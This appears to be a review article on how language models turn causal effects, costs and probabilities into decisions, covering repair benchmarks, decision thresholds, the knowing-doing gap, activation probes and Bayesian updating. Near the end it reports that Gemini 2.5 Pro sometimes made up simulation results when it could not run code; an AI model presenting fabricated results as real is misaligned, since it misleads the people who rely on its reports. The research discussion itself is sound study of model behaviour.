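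B(a) = max(0, [U(a) − U(nothing)] / [U(best) − U(nothing)])

U(a) is the average of the true objective if someone carries out action a. U(nothing) is the average if nobody changes anything, and U(best) is the average under the best fix a computer search found among sets of one to three controls. Lower is better for the breakfasts, so one can use the reduction in the score. B then gets 1 and A gets 31/126, or about 0.25.

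Meal C would score −0.22, but the formula replaces every negative value with zero, so C scores the same as keeping the usual breakfast. This rule makes sense for counting successful repairs, but it hides how often a recommendation made things worse.

Chen and colleagues count a fix as working if it recovers at least 90% of the benefit. They accept an answer only if the agent also explains the mechanism well enough, including which signal indicates the hidden cause, which signals merely vary with the outcome, and the direction of each lever's effect.

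The test covered twelve models and 54 worlds. GPT-6 Astra did best, with accepted answers in 43% of worlds, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. GPT-6 Astra's fix worked in 53% of worlds, so part of the shortfall comes from the explanations.

Each world has one of nine causal structures. The table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix for each.

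| Structure | What a working fix requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Changing the setting upstream of the problem, instead of something that only varies with the outcome | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | Relying on experiments, because the records leave out some cases | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | Moving a control in the opposite direction to the one the records suggest | 38% | 56% | 39% |
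| Instrument only | Finding the one setting that reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | Ignoring a control that changes the reported outcome but not the true objective | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Finding a middle dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Synergy pair | Combining two controls that work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes | Fixing two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
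| Hidden subtype | Treating only the subgroup that benefits, and fixing a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The Opus figures come from 540 worlds, 60 for each structure. The other two models were tested on six worlds per structure, with three runs of each, so their 6% is one success in 18 attempts, and differences of about ten points mean little.

The models did best on the surrogate trap. They almost always failed when a world had two independent causes, including the worlds with a hidden subtype. In three of the hidden-subtype worlds, Opus wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroup but left out the fix for the other cause. Such an answer is like choosing meal A, because it acts on a real effect but leaves much of the problem unsolved.

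### What the agents did with the evidence they had

A low score on the repair suite doesn't show that a model misuses correct effects, because these agents gather their own evidence, and one that never tests the right control has no correct effect to misuse. Liu and colleagues' agents also ran their own experiments, and in systems with linear effects, 94.4% of the errors that could be traced came from the design of those experiments. Only results for agents that already had the evidence bear directly on the breakfast problem.

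When an ACED agent had run a working fix as one of its experiments, it recommended that fix in 95% of episodes. But agents seldom got that far. Across the twelve models, they tested a true lever on its own in 55% of episodes but ran a working fix in only 20%.

The 95% is strong evidence about choosing an action but little evidence about adding separate effects, because an agent that tries a combination of controls sees the result of the whole combination and doesn't have to work it out. This is like being told that meal B scores 18 instead of having to calculate the score.

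The two GPT-6 models' failures more closely resemble the breakfast problem. The models tested the right variables in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of episodes, but ran a working fix in only about half. Their failed answers most often left out a second variable or used the wrong dose. So the models often knew which way each variable worked but still didn't put together an action that solved the problem. However, they may not have known how large the effects were at other doses, and Chen and colleagues say further controlled experiments are needed to separate failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

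ACED also has a question suite, in which the task states what the agent has to find out. On simple questions, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of the 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy with at least one version of the agent. On harder questions and decisions, the best combinations of model and agent scored 90% to 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among them, although it repaired almost nothing in the other suite. The hardest decisions required improving one outcome without harming another. Averaged over all the models, each type of agent got only 45% to 55% of these right.

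For this suite, Chen and colleagues had a language model mark every turn in which an agent obtained strong evidence, meaning that it had made the right comparison with adequate data and the result supported the correct answer. In runs without a turn limit, agents that reached strong evidence answered correctly 91% of the time, but about a third of the failed runs had also reached it. These figures are consistent. If 80 out of 100 runs reached strong evidence, about 7 of those would still fail, making up a third of roughly 20 failures. The labels are imperfect, as the marking model agreed with a human on 85% of a sample of 48 turns. Still, the error rate of about 9% among agents whose data already supported the correct answer is ACED's closest measure of how often agents misuse correct evidence.

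A different experiment suggests that models make more mistakes when they have to work out consequences themselves. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 20 invented genes, with one hidden fault in each network. They gave seven models the same logs of experiments on these networks, along with two possible faults, and asked which fault was present. When the prompt also listed what each fault would have produced in every experiment, the models were right in 88% to 100% of cases. When they had to derive those predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The task was harder than adding up the effects of a breakfast, because the prompt didn't describe how the genes affected one another. The models were also older, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and had to keep their answers short.

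The same simulations show that an agent can fix a problem without understanding its cause. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran its own experiments, it restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty to health but correctly diagnosed the fault in only 55%. In ACED, also, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation of the mechanism. A wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence that the advice will fail.

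Some ACED agents may have failed because their prompts no longer contained the evidence they had gathered. At each turn, the prompt contains only the latest result and the agent's own notes from the turn before, although code can still read the stored data. When Chen and colleagues supplied the full history instead, GPT-6 Astra's share of accepted answers rose from 41% to 56%, and the share for Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker model, rose from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 found working fixes in 52% of worlds, up from 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change. These comparisons are noisy, since two runs of GPT-6.1 Sol under identical conditions differed by 20 points. Still, some agents that seemed to use evidence poorly had probably taken poor notes, which is less of a risk when the prompt contains every effect from the start.

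More experiments helped as well, at least for Opus. With 30 instead of 15, its share of accepted answers rose from 17% to 30%.

A short program with no language model found a working fix in 51% of the 54 worlds, almost matching the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at 53%. The program measures the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of one or two of them. On the full set of 540 worlds, it succeeded in 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison favours the program a little, because it keeps all its data and names controls by their identifiers, while the agents depend on notes and write their requests in ordinary language. The program starts from correlations, which can mislead, but it tests them before acting on them. It still fixed none of the 120 worlds with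 competing causes or hidden subtypes.

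## Working out the better option and choosing another

Once ACED's agents had run a working fix, they recommended it in 95% of episodes, so models usually choose well after seeing that an action works. Most advice involves more uncertainty. When a person is deciding whether to guard against something that might never happen, the best choice depends on how likely it is and how bad each mistake would be. A model can judge the probability well and still choose the worse option.

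### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose a university has to decide whether to give a student extra academic support. If the student would have stayed anyway, the support wastes 100. If the student drops out without it, the university loses 1,000. The example comes from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on many such decisions.

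Let p be the probability that the student will drop out. Acting when there was no need is a false positive and costs c_FP, here 100. Failing to act when there was a need is a false negative and costs c_FN, here 1,000. The expected cost of an option is the cost of its mistake multiplied by the probability of that mistake:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of holding back = p × c_FN

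The two are equal when c_FP = p × (c_FP + c_FN), which gives the decision threshold:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

For the student, p* is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.091. Support is the better choice whenever the risk of dropping out is above 9.1%.

| Risk of dropping out | Expected cost of support | Expected cost of no support | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 50 | No support |
| 9.1% | 91 | 91 | Either |
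| 30% | 70 | 300 | Support |
| 60% | 40 | 600 | Support |

The third column shows why this is easy to get wrong. Doing nothing for a student with a 30% risk of leaving costs more than four times as much on average as acting, but it seems reasonable because the student will probably stay.

The threshold depends on the causal effect of support, because that effect determines how much money support saves. The figures of 100 and 1,000 assume that support always prevents the dropout. Suppose support costs 100 per student and a dropout costs the university 1,100. If support always works, it saves a net 1,000 on a student who would have left and wastes 100 on one who would have stayed, so the threshold is still 9.1%. If support prevents only half of dropouts, it saves an average of 550 on each student who would have left, before its own cost, so it is worth giving only when the risk of dropout is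 above 100/550, or 18.2%. An adviser who knows the effect of support but doesn't use it to set the threshold will support too many students or too few.

### Acting against a stated probability

Yamin and colleagues built their test from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure. They turned ten records from each into short descriptions. One describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and passed none of nine courses over two semesters. They combined each description with five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909. They also presented each decision in eight framings, such as an intervention, an insurance purchase, a bet or a trade, without changing the threshold. The prompts gave the costs or payoffs but never the threshold.

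The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability alone, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then started a new conversation, gave the same description along with the costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. Each model answered each version twice, which produced 16,000 decisions per model for each way of prompting.

This design separates two kinds of failure. Belief distortion is the distance between the model's first probability and the one it gives after seeing the costs. The costs aren't evidence of how likely the student is to leave, so the probability shouldn't change. Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability in the same answer, given the stated costs. Suppose a model first puts the student's risk at 20%. If it gives 20% again after seeing the costs and recommends no support, it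 makes a decision error. If it instead gives 5% and recommends no support, it makes no decision error, because 5% is below the threshold. But its belief has shifted by 15 points, and the student still gets no help.

Some movement is only chance, because these models vary their answers from one run to the next. Yamin and colleagues measured this variation by repeating prompts and removed it with the formula

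excess distortion = √(measured distortion² − chance distortion²)

or zero if the chance part was larger. A measured distortion of 0.13 with a chance level of 0.05 leaves an excess of 0.12.

They tested six small open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. When prompted for a direct answer, every model contradicted its own stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions, and the larger models did hardly any better. Excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24, enough to move a 20% risk below the student's threshold.

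Ignoring the costs could produce errors on this scale. If a model acted whenever the probability was above 50%, and its probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 30% of its decisions across the five pairs of costs would contradict those probabilities. Yamin and colleagues don't report whether the models used this rule, but it would be a natural one for a model that treats the question of whether to act as the question of whether the event will happen.

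Written reasoning helped the larger models a great deal. When prompted to estimate the probability, match payoffs to actions and compare expected values, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in 5% to 8% of decisions. The three smaller models still made errors in at least 15% of decisions, and sometimes in as many as half.

The direct answers are weak evidence that models work out the better option and then choose another, because the models may never have compared the expected costs. A direct answer had room for only a probability and an action, and Yamin and colleagues had switched off Qwen's separate reasoning mode. The 5% to 8% is a closer measure of this failure, although it also includes arithmetic mistakes.

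An error rate doesn't measure harm either, because it counts every wrong choice as one error. Withholding support at a stated risk of 10% costs the university 100 on average, when support would have cost 90. Withholding it at a stated risk of 60% costs 600 on average, when support would have cost 40.

### Training a model to follow the rule

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples of the right procedure (supervised fine-tuning). Each example repeated the model's own first probability and gave the action that followed from it. The examples never included the real outcome, so they taught the models to act consistently on their probabilities, not to estimate them more accurately. Even after perfect training, a model that wrongly puts a student's risk at 3% will consistently deny that student support.

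They trained one version of each model to answer directly and another to write out the calculation. To see whether the models had learned the rule or only the format of the examples, they kept five subjects out of training altogether and left out some framings each time.

The direct version improved on every model and did almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones. But when training left out a whole class of framings, such as both bets and trades, it still contradicted its stated probability in 16% to 43% of decisions. The version with written calculations did best overall. With familiar framings, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions after this training. With an unfamiliar class of framings, however, three of the six models did worse than they had before training when simply prompted to reason.

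Belief distortion followed the opposite pattern. Direct training cut the excess to between 0.02 and 0.12, and new framings raised it by at most 0.02, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. A model trained on loans and then used for diets will therefore probably follow the decision rule more reliably than it keeps its probabilities steady.

In a further experiment, half of the prompts left out one or both costs. For the student, the prompt might give the length of the intervention, about 45 minutes, instead of the cost of unnecessary support. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the right response is to give the probability, name the missing cost or costs, and make no decision. This matters for advice built on causal effects because a prompt can list every effect correctly but omit how the person weighs a side effect against a benefit.

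Before training, models that answered directly could correctly identify what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training them to answer directly raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma and at least 93% for the others. But these trained models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of cases where both costs were present. Models trained to write out their reasoning on this double task usually did even worse.

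Yamin and colleagues therefore divided the work between two trained models, which they call a routed system. The first model checks whether both costs are present and stops if they aren't. Otherwise, it passes the case to a second model, which was trained only on complete cases and writes out the calculation. An answer counted as right only if both the check and any decision were right. By this measure, the routed system had the best overall accuracy for five of the six model families and sizes, between 88% and 99%. For the smallest Gemma, it came within two points of the single trained model.

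### Larger models and the costs they assume

Much of the same team had already tested larger models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

Their test doesn't require knowing the costs. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has, the diagnosed patient should be no more likely to be ill than the other. In all 16 combinations of model and disease, the decisions contained extra information about who was ill. The amount was small for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Adding its decisions to its stated probabilities made predictions of the true diagnosis 4.9% more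 accurate on average, as measured by squared error, compared with 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

This complicates the results for small models. A decision that contradicts a stated probability may be the better of the two if it reflects something about the patient that the probability left out. An error rate of 5% to 8% therefore doesn't mean that 5% to 8% of the decisions were bad.

A model may also choose what looks like the worse option because it applies different costs from the user's. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used each model's probabilities and diagnoses to infer the costs that would best explain its decisions. They studied the same models and diseases, and found that the models had trouble both describing these costs and adopting the costs a user specified.

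Newer models do better, at least on a simpler decision. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, two Claude 5 models and two DeepSeek V4 models, each at three levels of reasoning. The models had to decide whether to send each patient to an emergency department. Some prompts included a statement, in ordinary words, of how many times worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone unnecessarily. A ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of 1/11, the same as for the student.

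GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning, and so did GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models when they could reason first. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions when the prompt changed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always changed their decisions in the right direction but not by enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to one.

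When the prompt gave no ratio, the models' decisions implied quite different ratios, and even one model's implied ratio could change with its level of reasoning. The consequences can be serious. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies, while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital. Yet GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, ranked patients by urgency very well, with an AUROC (the chance that a random emergency gets a higher probability than a random non-emergency) of at least 0.95. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly 50%.

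Unnecessary visits did not increase, which is odd if the only fault was a threshold set too high, because lowering a threshold normally sends in more patients who don't need care as well as more who do. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the implied costs explain only part of the poor result, and suggest that the service may not have applied any consistent set of costs. They couldn't examine the service directly, because its instructions are secret and the tested version is no longer available.

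These studies suggest that when a current frontier model gives advice from causal effects, it will usually take into account how bad each outcome would be if it has been given that information. Otherwise, it has to judge the trade-off itself. The breakfast question avoids much of this trade-off because one meal is better than the others on the only score that matters. The trade-off does arise when a person asks whether to take a medicine they might not need.

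### The knowing-doing gap

Researchers called this kind of failure the knowing-doing gap before any of these tests. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by scoring a model's calculation separately from its choice.

The study used a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons to collect the largest total reward. Each button gives rewards that vary randomly around its own average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the button with the best average so far earns a good reward, but an untried button might be better. A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

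The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted the "knowing" as correct if the model's calculation put the right button on top, which it did 87% of the time. They then compared this with the button it pressed. Even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed the top button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the second figure.)

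This is the clearest example of a model working out one option and choosing another, but the gap looks broader in this game than it is. UCB starts by trying every button once, and the model's typical mistake was to stay with a familiar button while others were untried. When the researchers made it try every button first, its results came close to UCB's. They conclude that models choose well once they have enough information about each action, which agrees with ACED. A prompt that lists the effects of every breakfast is more like the game after all the buttons have been tried.

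Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning and choices lead to higher rewards. After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tried more of the buttons, and in games with ten the share it tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward during training for each new button it tried raised the share it explored from 50% to 70%. Written reasoning was essential here too, since the model trained without it barely matched the untrained model that used it. The researchers describe the training as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they had measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train. The evidence for the trained models mostly concerns rewards and exploration.

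### Naming the right treatment without choosing it

A model that doesn't commit to any option can leave a person no better off than one that picks the wrong option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, looked for this in cancer care. They gave nine models 2,005 questions about what to do next for a patient, 1,586 from American treatment guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. A conventional program scored the answers, and two oncologists agreed with 93% of the scores in a sample.

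In 3.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 9.1% (Qwen 3.6-Plus) of the questions, the model's reasoning included the correct next step but its final answer didn't follow it. Often the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but then asked for more information. In other cases the choice depended on several biomarkers, and the model identified the one that mattered but listed treatments instead of choosing one.

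These percentages probably overstate how often a model had worked out the answer. A model can mention the right treatment among three candidates without knowing which one is right, and the oncologists checked the verdicts on the answers, not whether the reasoning had identified the correct step. The gap also accounts for only a small share of the failures. Qwen 3.6-Plus failed to give a fully correct answer to about 69% of the questions, so even its 9.1% is only about one failure in eight. For 42.1% of the questions, none of the nine models gave a correct answer.

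Making models more decisive may not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the most decisive of the nine, going ahead with a treatment or referral in 27% and 33% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the others. But on the guideline questions, both made dangerous commitments, such as choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible for it, about 21% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven. GPT-5.5 ranked sixth on these questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked last.

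The two Gemini models in the test show the same trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to request more evidence 155 times, and its successor only 4 times. Cases in which the model acted when it should have stopped rose from 56 to 158, and the share of correct answers on the guideline questions fell from 23% to 16%. The newer model had the smallest gap between what it mentioned and what it chose, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its greater readiness to act, often wrongly, rather than to better use of its knowledge.

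The threshold helps explain this. Waiting for another test is also an action, and it delays treatment. If a model rates a wrong treatment as far worse than a delay, it will recommend getting more information even when it ranks one treatment highest, and that can be consistent with its own assessment. About 84% of the guideline questions were of types that Zhang and colleagues describe as requiring more information before acting, so a general push to commit is bound to do harm in such a test.

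### Information inside the model

Some researchers look for the gap in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of in its written reasoning. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from these activations. If the probe succeeds where the model's own answer fails, the model may have computed the correct answer without using it, but the probe's success alone doesn't establish this.

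In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) draw that conclusion about Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. They gave it 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an overdose. A probe distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

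That number is hard to interpret because it is the difference between two kinds of measure. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases across all possible thresholds, while 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at the one threshold the model used. Two doctors can rank patients by risk in the same order, yet the more cautious one will send more of them to hospital. The program that scored the model's answers also missed many warnings, because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When the answers were scored with a better list of phrases, the model had flagged 72.9% of the hazards.

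The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that could only recognise which cases physicians had written would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also scored 96% at the model's earliest layer, before most of the processing, so it may have been detecting vocabulary and style there more than any judgement of danger.

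Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model by changing its activations. The best method added a fixed pattern, calculated from the difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. At high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method increased 20 features of the activations that were associated with hazards, and changed no answers. These methods may have been too crude, but the results would also be expected if the model made little use of the information the probe found when answering.

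*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of how a model can contain an answer it never gives. The model chooses whichever of two answers has the higher score. "Safe" always scores 0. "Hazard" scores −1 when there is a hazard and −2 when there isn't. The model always answers "safe" because 0 is higher than both, but anyone who can see the score for "hazard" can identify every hazard. The information passes from the activations to the scores, but the final comparison doesn't use it.

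Real models can have a similar mismatch. A probe learns from labelled examples which combination of activations separates the answers, while the model's output layer uses a fixed one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that partway through the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could use the activations to classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural before the model's output reflected the difference.

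To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see if the answer changes. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) did this with information about a speaker's emotions. Swapping the part that the output layer doesn't directly pick up had an effect of at most 0.02 on the model's answers, although a probe could decode emotions from that part. Swapping the part it does pick up had an effect of 0.50 in one condition. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), simple statistics about neighbouring symbols were easy to decode from a model's activations, but the model didn't seem to use them when the task required tracking a longer sequence.

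Results on questions about cause and effect are similarly mixed. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on 80 yes-or-no questions in which the evidence contradicted common sense, such as a statement that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 97% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 53% of the time. In one 7-billion-parameter model, removing the pattern that separated opposite answers almost eliminated the difference between the model's responses to paired questions with opposite answers, so the pattern did affect the output. However, strengthening it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Because the evidence contradicted common sense, the models' prior knowledge could also have overridden it.

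Ding and Zhang corrected 57% of that model's wrong answers by replacing its activations near the end of the computation with activations from a question where common sense and the evidence agreed. But activations at that stage largely determine the next word, so the replacement may have just copied the other question's answer. The result doesn't show that the model could have used the information it already had.

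A probe that identified meal B from a model's activations would likewise be weak evidence that the model had compared the breakfasts. A reply would be stronger evidence if it calculated 18 for B and 113 for A, stated that lower is better, and then recommended A.

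## When the supplied numbers contradict what the model expects

ChatDiet's almond answer relied on a general claim about tryptophan instead of the person's own nutrient effects. The claim came from the model's prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Prior knowledge is often right, so a model shouldn't discard it every time a prompt contradicts it. The weight it deserves depends on the evidence in the prompt.

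### Combining an expectation with evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining the two. It starts with the odds that a hypothesis is true and adjusts them for each new piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a model is 95% sure that fibre lowers a particular person's glucose, which is odds of 19 to 1. The person eats the same breakfast with and without extra fibre, and glucose rises more with the fibre. Glucose readings vary even after identical meals, as Hengist and colleagues found, so suppose this result is only 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 19 / 1.5, or about 12.7 to 1, and the model should still be 93% sure. After three such results in a row it should be 85% sure, and after eight, 43%. (This treats the results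 as independent. If one faulty sensor produced all eight, they count for much less.)

A model that keeps recommending fibre after one odd breakfast is therefore right to lean on its prior knowledge.

Now suppose the prompt states that each gram of fibre adds 2 points to this person's glucose score, and that this effect is known. If the model has to take the statement as true, its expectation about fibre no longer matters. The model might instead treat the statement as a report that could be wrong. If that report is 1,000 times more likely when fibre doesn't lower this person's glucose than when it does, the odds that fibre lowers it fall to 19 / 1,000, a probability of about 2%. In both cases, the model should stop recommending fibre.

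A number with no stated origin is harder to judge. Yang and Rahmani's system estimated each person's effects from about fifteen meals, and a sensible adviser would discount a surprising effect from so little data. The evaluator may know from the reference model that the effect is correct, but the language model has no access to that reference. A prompt should therefore include how the effect was obtained and for whom.

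A model's prior knowledge also comes mostly from text about other people. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) argues that a model trained on population data can reliably find the best treatment for one patient only under certain conditions, usually including detailed information about that patient. Otherwise, its recommendations may be strongly biased.

### When the evidence is a set of examples

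In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on prior knowledge when a prompt contains examples instead of stated effects. They tested five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.2) with extended reasoning switched off.

Each of their 25 tasks used a textbook formula in which two inputs play different roles. For instance, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. In every example, the depth and width were equal, so the numbers couldn't show which mattered more. The models then had to predict the bending of beams whose depth and width differed, so only the names "depth" and "width" could help them.

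The researchers scored each set of predictions on a scale from +1 (followed the textbook roles) to −1 (followed the reversed roles). When they swapped the two names in the prompt, the predictions usually moved with the names. When the prompt had no names, the median score was 0.

They then contradicted the names in 12 of the tasks, by replacing some of the five examples with ones in which the width acted like the depth. Comparing prompts with and without names gives the prior weight:

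prior weight = (score with names − score without names) / (1 − score without names)

A prior weight of 0 means that the names made no difference, and 1 means that the examples had no effect on the predictions. With no contradicting examples, the median scores were 0.89 with names and 0 without, so the prior weight was 0.89. With five contradicting examples, the scores were −0.24 with names and −0.86 without, so the prior weight was 0.62 / 1.86, or about a third.

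The prior weight varied widely between models. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, it was 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. It also ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across tasks. In the soil strength task, where it was 1.00, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

In a longer version with 20 examples, the prior weight fell towards zero as more of them contradicted the names. Ma and colleagues compared this decline with a simple Bayesian calculation, in which the probability of the textbook roles after k contradicting examples is

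P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb))

Here a is the strength of the expectation that the names create, and b is the strength of each contradicting example, both measured in log odds. The fibre calculation has the same form, with a = ln 19 and b = ln 1.5. The researchers fitted a and b using prompts with up to five contradicting examples, then predicted the prior weights for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20. For four of the five models, the predictions correlated with the observed weights at 0.87 or higher. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, whose scores were far from the predicted ones.

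This shows that four models changed their predictions in a Bayesian pattern, but not that they did so by the right amount, because a and b came from the models' own behaviour. The contradicting examples contained no noise, so someone who knew the formula could have worked out from a single example that the roles were reversed. By that standard, a prior weight of a third after five contradicting examples is too high, although the models had no room to do the calculation.

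In the same study, the models' prior knowledge improved predictions when they had a few examples but produced poor predictions on its own. On 20 real datasets, adding the variable names to a prompt with five examples raised R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, by 0.34. With 100 examples, adding the names raised it by only 0.04. With the names and no examples, R² was −0.34, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

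In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely rigidly on their prior knowledge and concluded that they don't. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find the best chemical reaction, protein or material in seven datasets. Some prompts gave the real chemical names, some gave only chemical properties, and some removed the chemistry altogether.

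The researchers had another language model read each piece of the first model's written reasoning and estimate the probability it assigned to each option being part of the best answer. They used the fact that a rational person can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. If the model's strong beliefs tend to weaken when new data arrive, it had overreacted to earlier data, and if they tend to grow stronger, it is holding on to its existing beliefs too firmly.

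All five models overreacted with all three kinds of prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones, as if those results had replaced most of what the models expected. Random errors in measuring beliefs can look like overreaction, because a belief measured too high will probably come out lower next time. Akke and colleagues corrected for this.

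An average can still hide particular expectations that a model never revises. In this study, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that adjusts how a catalyst works), whether or not they could reason first. A model that never tests an option gets no results that could change what it expects from that option.

The two studies' findings could be reconciled if models don't distinguish well between strong and weak evidence. Akke and colleagues describe earlier experiments with card draws, in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and language models also overreacted to weak evidence. Ma's examples were strong evidence because they were exact, while the first few results in a huge search are weak evidence. A model could therefore underreact to the examples and overreact to the early search results. This explanation remains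 a guess, because the studies also differed in whether the models could reason before answering.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every model's confidence in a hypothesis rose on average after supporting evidence and fell on average after contrary evidence, but the size of the change varied widely between models.

### When the prompt states the numbers

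An adviser that receives causal effects doesn't have to infer them from examples. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) studied a comparable case in which the prompt gave all the numbers that Bayes' rule requires. They invented protein families and gave models the starting probability of each family and exact descriptions of what each experiment would show. The models chose up to six experiments and updated the probabilities after each result.

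Without reasoning, all five models updated poorly, and their final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a program using Bayes' rule. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. The models set up the calculation correctly, and their remaining errors were in the arithmetic.

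A harder version needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need, but it sometimes made up the simulation's results when it couldn't run code. When it could, its results matched the program's.

These results suggest that a reasoning model can combine stated numbers correctly. They don't show that it will do so when the numbers contradict what it expects, because the proteins were invented and the model had no expectations about them. Combining numbers may also be harder over a long conversation than over six experiments. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates moved further from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

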